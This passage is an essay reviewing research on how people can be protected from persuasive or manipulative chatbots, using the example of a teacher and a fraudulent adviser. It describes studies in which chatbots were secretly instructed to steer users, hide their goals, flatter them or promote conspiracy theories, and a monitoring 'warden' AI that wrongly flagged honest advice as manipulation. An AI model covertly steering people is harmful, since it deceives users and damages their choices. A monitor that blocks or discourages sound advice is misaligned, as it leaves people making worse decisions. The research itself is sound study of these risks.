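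Knowing that someone has a commercial interest in a recommendation should be more useful than knowing that a machine wrote it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on 2,012 regular e-book readers. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, which they would receive after the study. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. 22.4% of people picked a sponsored book when the search page placed those books near the top, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to steer people towards them.

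Another group used the same kind of chatbot, but the researchers warned them beforehand that it would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label beside it. In this group, 55.5% still picked a sponsored book. The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 10 points or more, so the warning may have helped a little, but it left most of the chatbot's influence intact.

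After the shopping task, the researchers asked people whether the system had favored any products, and if so which. The accuracy score for these answers was 17.9% without the labels and only 35.1% with them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and didn't use it to reassess the chatbot's advice. Their analysis of the conversations makes this plausible. The tactic most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book was adding caveats and warnings to the other books, followed by describing them flatly. Much of the steering therefore took place in the descriptions of books that had no label. Similarly, a flag on the adviser's fund might do little if the adviser had spent three weeks criticising the teacher's existing pension.

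A flag can also change what people think of the sender without changing the sender's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A stronger version added that such validation can harm relationships and well-being.

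Both banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for with the banners, and Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot's influence may work through that feeling.

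### A warning that halved persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a much better result with a 57-word warning. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information." It also said that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may select information to favor one side. The warning is long for a flag, but it is general and contains no facts about the particular conversation.

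In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. Both models had instructions to change people's views, and participants gave their opinions before and after the conversation. In the combined results, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). That is only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because many of the conversations hadn't changed people's views much to begin with. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

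One group in the second study also learned which side the model would argue for, but this extra detail made no detectable difference. Perhaps people could easily work out which side themselves once they knew the model might favor one.

The warning may have succeeded because it gave people information they lacked. Gallegos and colleagues' label identified an author but not a motive, and online shoppers have already seen the word "Sponsored" many times. *Alcohol Counter-Advertising and the Media* describes a similar "ceiling effect" with alcohol labels, which can't teach drinkers about risks they already know. By contrast, many chatbot users may never have considered that a third party could instruct a chatbot to win them over, or that the chatbot could mislead them by selecting facts. The warning gave them some persuasion knowledge about chatbots and a cue to use it.

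This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the banner about sycophancy was probably news to many people too. The experiments also differed in what people had to give up if they heeded the warning. Orchinik and Rand's models argued against each participant's opinion, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle of the scale, so people who doubted the model could usually keep their original view. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, doubting the chatbot meant that people had to consider whether they owed somebody an apology. The shoppers had no earlier choice to return to, and a sponsored book might still be a good one. None of these experiments separates the effect of new information from the effect of having a comfortable view to return to.

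The teacher is probably more like the people who used the flattering chatbot. After three weeks she likes the adviser and hopes the fund is real. Believing a flag would mean giving up that hope, so she may trust the adviser a little less and still send the money.

Participants in Orchinik and Rand's study read the warning once and had one conversation, so nobody knows how well it would work the fiftieth time. They discussed political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand say that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs, which would include a belief that the adviser's fund closes at midnight.

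The largest gap in the studies is that they can't show whether the warning would also make people reject fair and accurate arguments, because both models always had instructions to persuade. The warning could halve the effect of good advice as well as manipulation. Trust in AI barely fell, but that is only weak reassurance, since someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss a particular argument.

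### Obeying without understanding

A flag can change behavior without improving anyone's judgment, as happened when Google changed the certificate warnings in its Chrome browser in 2014. A browser shows these warnings when it can't confirm that a website is what it claims to be, or when the encryption is too weak. Sometimes an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the website's owner has just set something up wrongly. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, wanted users to understand the threat or, failing that, to do the safe thing and leave the site.

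Researchers replaced the technical language in a browser security warning with a short, plain text. The old warning mentioned a certificate from an entity that the computer's operating system didn't trust, while the new one began "Your connection is not private." They then asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, up from 37.7% but still about the rate expected from guessing. Most people also greatly overestimated how much of their data was at risk.

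The team also changed the design, making the safe option a bright blue button and moving the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced", where it appeared as grey text. They call this "opinionated design". In a field experiment, users turned back at 30.9% of the old warnings. The new text in the old design raised this to 32.1%, and the new text in the new design raised it to 58.3%. After the general release, the rate among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%.

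Almost all of the improvement came from the design, not the explanation. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that they failed at the goal they considered more important. They also couldn't tell which warnings involved real attacks, so nobody knows how many of the extra people who turned back avoided an attack and how many left a harmless website. Under the distinction drawn from Elgin's work, a blue button that takes the user away from the site belongs with "Don't send the money" because it works by recommending an action, whether or not she has learned anything to reason from.

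People may also trust a flag that is wrong. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) mislabelled news headlines in three experiments with 1,313 people and found that participants still relied on the labels. Horne and Nevo think this reliance makes sense because most warning labels people have seen so far were correct. A similar argument supports deferring to an AI with a good track record. The weakness in both arguments is that people can keep trusting a source after it becomes less accurate, especially if automated systems start labelling far more material and make more mistakes.

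### What people infer from a missing flag

Flags also affect messages that don't carry them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that if fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, readers find the others more believable. The paper starts with a mathematical model of a reader who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The reader has initial estimates of how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how often they make mistakes. A warning lowers this reader's belief in the headline, and the absence of a warning raises it.

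Suppose 10 of every 100 messages are manipulative, and the teacher thinks her protective AI catches 8 of them and never flags an honest one. She would then expect 2 of the 92 unflagged messages to be manipulative, or about one in 46. If the AI actually catches only 3, then 7 of the 97 unflagged messages are manipulative, or about one in 14. She is right to feel safer when she sees no flag, but she feels much safer than she should because she overestimates the AI. Her mistake most benefits skilled senders who have learned to avoid detection.

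Pennycook and colleagues tested whether tagging some false headlines makes untagged ones seem more accurate. Each of 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines, and in one group 6 of the false ones carried a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The tag lowered accuracy ratings by about 3 points out of 100. Participants in that group rated untagged headlines, both true and false, about 1 point higher than participants who saw no tags did. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

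A second experiment, with 1,568 people, put a more conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked people what they would share. The stamp reduced willingness to share a false headline from 29.8% to 16.1%, but willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2%. The stamps still did more good than harm overall because they covered so many of the false headlines. If both effects stayed the same size, the stamps would do more harm than good when they covered fewer than about a third of the false headlines.

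In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with labels for AI-generated images. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social media posts, which paired true or false claims with real or AI-generated pictures. The labels slightly improved people's judgments of false claims with AI pictures, from 82.1% correct to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

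The researchers had explained that the labels indicated only how the picture was made, but people still treated them as verdicts on the claim. They may have believed more of the false claims with real photographs because of an implied truth effect, or because the labels drew their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of labels on headlines didn't find this side effect, so it may depend on the material.

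When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped verified headlines "TRUE", people could tell that unstamped headlines hadn't been checked, and the implied truth effect disappeared. This would be harder to do in the teacher's inbox. Her AI examines every message, so a missing flag does mean that the message passed, but she doesn't know how reliable the check is. A "Checked" stamp could make matters worse by making a fraud that the AI missed look verified. It might be better for the AI to mark messages that it can't assess, such as an offer from a firm it can find no information about.

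### Warnings that people stop noticing

Habituation means that people respond less to something they encounter repeatedly. Felt and colleagues considered whether Chrome's new warning worked only because it was unfamiliar. Several months after the release, users were still turning back from 61% of warnings, so novelty can't explain the whole improvement. But most users saw no more than one of these warnings a month, and a protective AI that scans every message would interrupt its user far more often.

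Most of an AI's flags could easily be mistakes, even if the AI is accurate. Suppose a teacher receives 1,000 messages a month, and 5 of them are manipulative. Her AI catches 4 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest messages, or about 20. Roughly 20 of the 24 flags she sees are false alarms, so she has good reason to think that a flag is usually wrong.

Experience can undermine even a correct warning. In *Warning*, Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues explain that an informative warning can backfire because it may draw attention to the behavior it warns against. That behavior is often rewarding, as texting while driving is, and people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare disasters. Answering a friendly stranger is also usually pleasant and harmless. Each time the teacher ignores a flag and nothing happens, she learns that ignoring flags is fine, and she may go on believing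 that until ignoring one costs her the pension.

False alarms can also make people trust other warnings less. Felt and colleagues worried that people confuse certificate warnings, which are often false alarms, with the more reliable warnings about malware and phishing. They used a full red background only for the more serious malware and phishing warnings, so that users could tell them apart. A protective AI could similarly use different notices for a pushy newsletter and a probable theft.

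An AI can reduce habituation by flagging only the messages it is most confident are manipulative. But then more manipulative messages get through without a flag, and the teacher, who has learned that her AI's rare flags are usually right, may trust unflagged messages even more. An AI that uses only flags has to accept some of one problem to reduce the other.

### The five questions for flags

Flags leave the original message available in full. This is the strongest point in their favor, since the teacher may know something the AI doesn't.

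She sees 24 notices a month but has no record of the 976 messages the AI decided not to flag, or of how close any of them came to getting a flag. Those decisions can influence her too, as the implied truth effect shows.

Flags are weakest at giving reasons a person can check. "Possible scam" gives no reason at all. Orchinik and Rand's warning gives one, but it is about language models in general, so she still has to find out whether it applies to the adviser.

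She can dismiss a flag in a second. The doubt it raises may last longer, and that could be unfair to an honest adviser, who can't see the flag and so can't respond to it.

Finally, the teacher decides what to do, at least formally. Chrome's users could also decide for themselves, yet the change of design altered what happened after about a quarter of all warnings. The decision is largely the teacher's if the AI shows her a plain notice and makes replying as easy as deleting. She can still reply if it shows a bright "Delete" button and hides the reply option in a menu, but the designer then has a large influence on whether she does.

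## Adding context: who is speaking, why and how

Context gives the teacher facts for judging the adviser's message, whereas a plain flag leaves her to work out for herself what might be wrong with it. These facts can be about what the sender wants (the adviser earns a commission on the fund), what tactics the sender uses (a midnight deadline), or what the message leaves out (no regulator lists the firm). Researchers have tested disclosures of aims and tactics in experiments with chatbots. Most of the evidence on supplying missing facts comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X where contributors attach short, sourced notes to misleading posts.

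### What the sender wants

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, found that labeling a chatbot as AI did not make its arguments less persuasive, but a fuller disclosure did. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults each gave their views on one of 60 policies before and after exchanging a few messages with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, identifying the chatbot as AI. For the third group, the card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, quoted the instructions, and revealed that one of them was to hide this goal.

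Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points out of 100 with the full disclosure, compared with about 13 in each of the other two groups. The AI label gave people almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of each group knew they had talked to a chatbot. People who saw the full disclosure were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported mentally arguing with the chatbot more. They were no angrier than the others, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

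The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested also cut persuasion by about half, and naming the side the model would take had no detectable further effect. Perhaps both disclosures work mainly by telling people that the chatbot has a goal of its own, and the details matter less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't settle this, because they tested disclosure of the aim, the method and the concealment together.

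People who saw the disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, although the chatbot had been instructed to persuade with facts and evidence. A health authority that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might lose influence in the same way, even if everything the chatbot wrote was true.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, which is the disclosure that made no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, under which an advertisement must name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data for targeting, explain how. Because a disclosure of purpose depends on what the deployer, the organisation running the chatbot, chooses to report, they want such disclosures to be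 binding and open to audit. They accept that AI labels may still help elsewhere, since people scrolling through a feed may not know who or what made a picture.

An adviser who is defrauding the teacher won't be truthful about their aim, even if the law requires it. Her AI would have to find that aim in a document, such as the fund's published commission rates, or infer it from the conversation. She can look up a commission rate, but she has no way to check a guess like "this person is after your savings" before midnight.

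### How the message tries to move her

DISARM, the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, exposes manipulative tactics while a conversation is still going on. It works in three steps.

1. Identify. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in its latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appears under any reply that uses a manipulative tactic.
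2. Explain. If the user clicks on a tagged reply, the interface highlights the phrase in question and names the tactic, such as flattery or scarcity. It adds a sentence about how the tactic may be affecting the user, and a line about the hidden incentive it may serve.
3. Track. A summary in the style of a nutrition label shows what share of the replies used a tactic, which tactics and incentives appeared, and what a healthier assistant would have done. It stays folded in a corner until the user opens it.

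The designers arrived at this version after watching twelve people use an earlier one, which had a permanent panel beside the conversation listing every tactic so far in detail. People rarely used the panel and said the amount of information was overwhelming. They did read the tags, which took no effort, and opened the explanations when they wanted more. One participant had felt the chatbot "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the tags named the tactic. When the manipulation was already obvious, people had little reason to look at any of the features.

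In the main experiment, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had picked from a short list. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. People moved 15.30 points out of 100 towards that belief without DISARM and 3.30 points with it. Their confidence in their own answers rose by about 11 points with or without the disclosures. The disclosures made people much less inclined to think the chatbot had good intentions, but had a smaller effect on their plans to follow its advice.

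The researchers also sorted the 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote. About 40% showed no resistance. Users disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4%, with an argument, a counterexample or a fact about their own situation, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's belief, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start. Challenging the chatbot's motives had no reliable link with which way people moved. Knowing that the adviser may have an agenda might therefore be most useful to users as a reason to examine the advice, even if they never mention the agenda.

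The 78% reduction depended on information that no real protective AI would have. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and which incentive to use, if any, and DISARM's interface displayed that plan without having to detect anything. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels agreed with theirs at only 0.01 to 0.11.

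Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so nobody knows how a mistaken tag would affect an honest one. It might well reduce the honest chatbot's influence just as much. People also received the notice, the tags, the explanations and the summary together, so the opening notice alone may have caused much of the effect.

### What the message leaves out

Someone has to decide which missing facts to show beside a message. On X's Community Notes, contributors propose notes and rate each other's, and X displays a note if enough people "from different points of view" find it helpful. To select notes, X uses a bridging algorithm, which favors those that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp publish any note it liked.

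The algorithm doesn't ask anyone about their politics. It infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the result closely follows the divide between left and right. In simplified form, the model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

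The last term accounts for support that comes from political agreement. What remains is the note's helpfulness score, and X displays the note if that score passes a threshold.

Suppose 100 equally generous people, 80 on the left and 20 on the right, rate two notes. Note A gets votes from all 80 on the left but only 8 on the right, for a total of 88. Note B gets 64 from the left and 16 from the right, for a total of 80. A majority vote would rank A higher. The model gives both sides' opinions equal weight and treats the gap between them as slant, so A scores 70%, halfway between 100% and 40%. B has 80% support on each side and scores 80%, so it ranks above A. The real algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, which makes it hard for a late note to appear.

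Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, tracked reposts of 237,677 posts and estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading ones by 62.0% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users would delete their own posts. In an experiment described in *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), people found notes that explain why a post is misleading much more trustworthy than bare misinformation flags, mainly because of the explanation, which suggests why a note may work better than a flag.

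However, reposting is an indirect measure of judgment. Someone may believe a post but not share it because the note would embarrass them. Users whose posts are corrected don't seem to learn much either, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

The system's main weaknesses are delay and gaps in coverage. For health-related posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone proposed a note and another 7.2 hours before the raters reached a verdict. At that pace, a correction to something posted at 8 a.m. would appear after 1 a.m. the next day, too late for a midnight deadline. Nearly 88% of the notes never collected enough ratings for a verdict.

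Opposing sides also find it hard to agree on the subjects that divide them most. According to a report cited in *Community Notes* (2025), 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation in 2024 never won enough agreement to appear. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) describes research that found the system missed the vast majority of false claims about the American midterm elections. Meta uses bridging too, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Readers therefore can't conclude much from the absence of a note.

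### Notes that an AI writes

Since September 2025, X has tried to close these gaps by letting AI systems propose notes, while human contributors still decide which ones appear. In the first seven months, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 18.0% of AI notes reached the public, compared with 8.9% of human ones. AI notes took about 304 ratings for every one published, compared with 908 for human notes, which matters because volunteers' attention is scarce. Both kinds took a median of about six hours to get a verdict.

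AI writers tend to choose different posts from human writers, which could explain some of their success. Li and Bakker partly addressed this by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, center and right all found the AI notes more helpful on average. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smaller towards both extremes, especially on the right. Raters also described the AI notes as better sourced and more neutrally worded. But fewer of them appeared publicly, largely because X's rules made the AI wait until enough users had flagged a post, and by then people had often already written a note.

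By June 2026 AI was writing most published notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X's parent company, report that their own AI writer produced 52% of published notes. The number of notes published each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. The increase came partly from posts that people had not written notes for, since 42% of posts with a published note had only AI notes.

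X has also tested notes that an AI drafts and people help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that human suggestions made these notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But too few people took part, and the notes appeared less often than those written by humans or AI alone.

Human raters still make the final choice, but a few operators now supply many of the notes they choose from. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. The news site Indicator adds that the topics and languages AI writers cover reflect how their operators set them up. X's writer also uses a model trained on what raters found helpful in the past. This should make its notes more acceptable to both sides, but if raters share a blind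 spot, the model will probably learn it too.

The teacher can't use any of this for a private conversation, because no crowd sees the adviser's messages. Her AI could still apply the principle by asking whether someone on the adviser's side would accept a note as fair. An honest adviser could accept "The message gives no source for the midnight deadline" and might reply with a source, but would reject "The adviser is rushing you so that you won't check."

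### When context becomes a verdict

A list of true facts can mislead because of which facts it includes. Suppose the AI reports that the adviser's account is five weeks old. If 60% of fraudulent advisers and 30% of honest ones have accounts that new, the fact doubles the odds of fraud. A teacher who had put the chance of fraud at one in ten should now put it at about 18%. Without the 30% figure, she may well take the account's age as near proof. New accounts also usually have few posts and no reviews, so an AI that listed all three facts would present much the same evidence three times.

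The wording can also contain the conclusion. "This message says the fund closes at midnight" describes the message, while "This message uses false urgency" is a claim that the deadline isn't real, which is what she needs to find out. "Manipulative" is worse because it judges the sender's methods and often implies a motive. The poor agreement between DISARM's own designers shows how uncertain such a label can be, even for people who have studied the subject. An AI that displayed it as plain fact would hide that uncertainty from the person who has to act on it.

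Explanations can also be one-sided by design. DISARM describes how a phrase may be influencing the user and which hidden incentive it may serve, but doesn't offer an innocent reading of the phrase. X's system has a similar bias when AI writes the notes. Human contributors can add a note to a post they mark as "not misleading", and in 17.6% of cases they didn't call the post misleading. R Street Institute found that X's interface accepts notes from AI writers only on posts they classify as misleading. When raters rejected an AI note, their most common complaint was that the post didn't need one. In one case the AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

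One argument for naming tactics is that a name can give the teacher something to check. If her AI highlights the words about midnight and calls them "time pressure", she can decide whether the description fits and phone the fund to ask about the closing date. She may also recognise the same pressure next month in a message from somebody else, although the DISARM experiment can't confirm that because it covered only one conversation.

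This defense works best when the name refers to something in the message. It works less well for hidden aims, which the user can't see and an AI usually has to infer. The two experiments suggest that aims may be the most valuable thing to disclose, but their disclosures were certain to be right because the researchers had written the chatbots' instructions. A protective AI that doesn't know the adviser's aim can show the teacher the facts it has, such as the commission rate and the unsupported deadline, and let her judge the adviser's motives herself. That will probably protect her less than correctly stating the aim would, but if the adviser is honest, it does less damage than wrongly alleging one.

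### Where context stands on the five questions

The adviser's message remains available to DISARM users. But when a user opens an explanation, the interface highlights every reply that uses the same kind of pressure and dims the others, which could include the adviser's best answers.

The teacher can see the facts her AI put beside the message, but not the ones it looked up and left out. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and its data so that outsiders can audit them. A personal AI could do something similar by keeping a list of everything it checked, including searches that found nothing, such as one for complaints about the firm.

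Context is much better than a flag at giving people reasons they can check. Every AI note in R Street Institute's data cited at least one web page, as did 87.8% of human notes. But a link helps only if somebody opens it, and people rarely ask for evidence. Only 1.1% of messages from DISARM users demanded sources or proof.

She can close the panel as easily as she can dismiss a flag, and in both cases the doubt can linger. If the AI learns the next day that the regulator lists the firm under another name, it should tell her at least as prominently as it told her the firm was not listed.

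She still decides what to do with the money, but the AI chooses which facts she has when she decides. She regains some of that control if she can ask for other facts, such as how often funds like this one actually close at a day's notice.

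## Arguing back on the user's behalf

Adding context gives the teacher facts and leaves her to work out what follows from them. An AI that argues back also draws the conclusion and defends it when she disagrees. A second AI can read along while she chats with the adviser and send her private notes on what is wrong with the adviser's case. Or it can come in later, once she believes in the fund, and try to talk her out of it. Experiments on both forms report large effects, but it is much less clear whether people judge better afterwards or have only given in to a second persuader.

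### A second AI in the conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) call the second AI a warden. It sees everything the user and the adviser write, but not the adviser's private reasoning, and it can't stop or change a message. After each message from the adviser, it either stays silent or sends the user a note that the adviser can't see. The note gives a risk level, then a warning of two or three sentences that includes one concrete thing to do.

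In the user study, 120 people each made four decisions with the help of an AI: which of two candidates to hire, which of three funds to invest in, which of two strategies to pitch to a board, and how much file access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four tasks, picked at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to a fund that paid the broker a high fee. In the other two it helped honestly. Some participants had a warden for all four tasks, and the rest never had one.

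Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board pitch and only 19 for hiring, where the drop could be chance. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging because the AI on the teacher's phone may well be less capable than whatever is writing to her.

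The warden also did some damage. When the adviser was honest, participants made the better decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate, 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden present. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering. When an honest adviser raised doubts about one participant's chosen candidate, Jordan, the warden's note described this as "aiming to unseat your decision," although a good colleague on a hiring committee would also raise doubts about a favorite. In the investment task, the warden reinforced the caution of some participants who were already inclined to avoid the worst possible outcome. It also treated the honest adviser's interest in the best average return as possibly manipulative, although the participants' stated goal was to maximise their returns.

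Not all of the warden's interference was harmful. When participants refused to give an honest coding assistant a folder it had good reason to request, they usually offered something narrower, such as the one file it needed. In the honest version of the board pitch, the warden moved people towards the better choice.

In the hiring and investment examples, the warden backed whatever the person already leaned towards. That is sensible against a manipulator, but not with an honest adviser, who is useful mainly because they can change your mind. The warden may have done this partly because it was instructed to step in if the user showed signs of "being swayed inappropriately". An AI can't recognise inappropriate swaying without some view of its own about what the user ought to decide.

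Wachowiak and colleagues don't know why the warden worked. People may have responded to the advice in its notes, to the alert itself, or to having a watcher in the conversation. If the alert was enough, a simple flag would have worked as well. The conversations were short, at 9 to 11 turns, and the adviser was a stranger. The teacher, by contrast, has liked her adviser for three weeks, and a note that supported her current leanings would encourage her to invest.

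### Talking someone out of a belief

Researchers have studied rebuttals after the fact for longer. In 2024, Thomas Costello and others published an experiment in which people told a chatbot why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the chatbot answered those reasons respectfully and with evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports that belief fell by 22% and that the reduction lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without counter-evidence, so the evidence seems to have mattered more than the chatbot's patience or politeness.

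Across four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference between the sizes of these two effects could be due to chance.

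The researchers then told the first group that the AI had misled them, and had them talk to another AI that rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In the second experiment, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it started.

This result is about as good as one could hope for, but the conditions were easy. The correction came within minutes, before people had risked anything on the new belief. The researchers measured its effect straight away, so nobody knows whether it lasts. The correction also began with an admission that the AI had deceived them. Nobody will admit to the teacher that her adviser deceived her, so her AI would have to show her that the adviser had lied before it could expect a similar effect.

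Two other results suggest that the corrections do more than push people in the opposite direction. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also got a correction of any false claims in that case, and their belief stayed at its new, lower level. Costello and colleagues also asked people in that experiment to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Hearing the case against the theory made people less willing to spread it, on average even if their belief hadn't fallen. Perhaps the teacher could still half-believe in the fund but decide not to put her savings into it.

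### What people can do once the AI is gone

If the AI talks the teacher out of this fund, she may still face the next adviser without help. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month to find out whether people learn anything from such conversations. In three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Then they judged some new items alone.

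Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. When people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline was in spotting fakes, and people still recognised real news about as well as before.

The evidence for this decline is limited. The study started with 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. It had no control group that judged the news every two weeks without an AI, so people may have done worse in week 4 because the items were harder or the task had become boring. The new items also came at the end of a 40-minute session. At the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. This pattern fits tiredness or short-term reliance on the chatbot at least as well as a lasting loss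 of skill. The study also found no sign of improvement, although more than a quarter of the participants went from doubting the chatbot to feeling that it had taught them something.

The experiment on the fact-checking system Althea was larger and did have comparison groups. Churina and colleagues divided 961 Americans into four groups, each with a different task, and tested them immediately. Ten days later, the participants who came back took another test without the system, on claims that nobody in the study had seen before.

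| What people did | Correct on the day | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Read Althea's verdict with its evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Explored the evidence with Althea, step by step | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Checked the claim on their own | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Both kinds of AI help gave the best results on the day, but neither left people with any detectable skill. When the researchers asked about the original claims again, accuracy in the two Althea groups had also dropped from about 85% to about 58%, not far above the 49% among people who had read unrelated news.

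The people who checked claims on their own are hard to compare with the other groups, though they seem to have done best. Churina and colleagues recruited them later instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time. Only 45.8% of them came back for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, so those who returned may have been unusually able or keen. The researchers' checks suggest that this doesn't explain the whole gap. But these people also practised and took the test under the same conditions, while the Althea users took it without a tool they had just got used to. They also gave their second session the lowest rating of any, 3.5 out of 5.

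Leaving people to search for themselves can also mislead them. Churina and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to look up claims online increased their belief in false ones. On the night of the deadline, a search for the fund's name might take the teacher to the adviser's website.

Churina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between verifying a claim and learning to verify. How much this matters depends on how often the person will need the skill. A client can rely on a lawyer's advice about a house purchase without learning the law. Similarly, if a fraud on this scale reaches the teacher once in ten years, it may be enough for the AI to be right that night. But if doubtful messages arrive every week, an AI that wins each argument for her takes away most of her practice.

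### Why being right doesn't show that someone judged

Suppose the AI wins the argument and the teacher keeps her savings. She now has a true belief about the fund. She might have it because she saw what was wrong with the adviser's story, or because the AI had more to say than the adviser did.

The evidence makes the second explanation a serious worry. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Costello and colleagues found that an AI could move people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it, although a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger, and people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that nobody can check facts in the middle of a conversation, so claims that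 look factual persuade people even when they are false.

If a protective AI persuades the teacher in the same way, she ends up right only because the AI was right, and her own thinking would not have protected her from an AI that was wrong.

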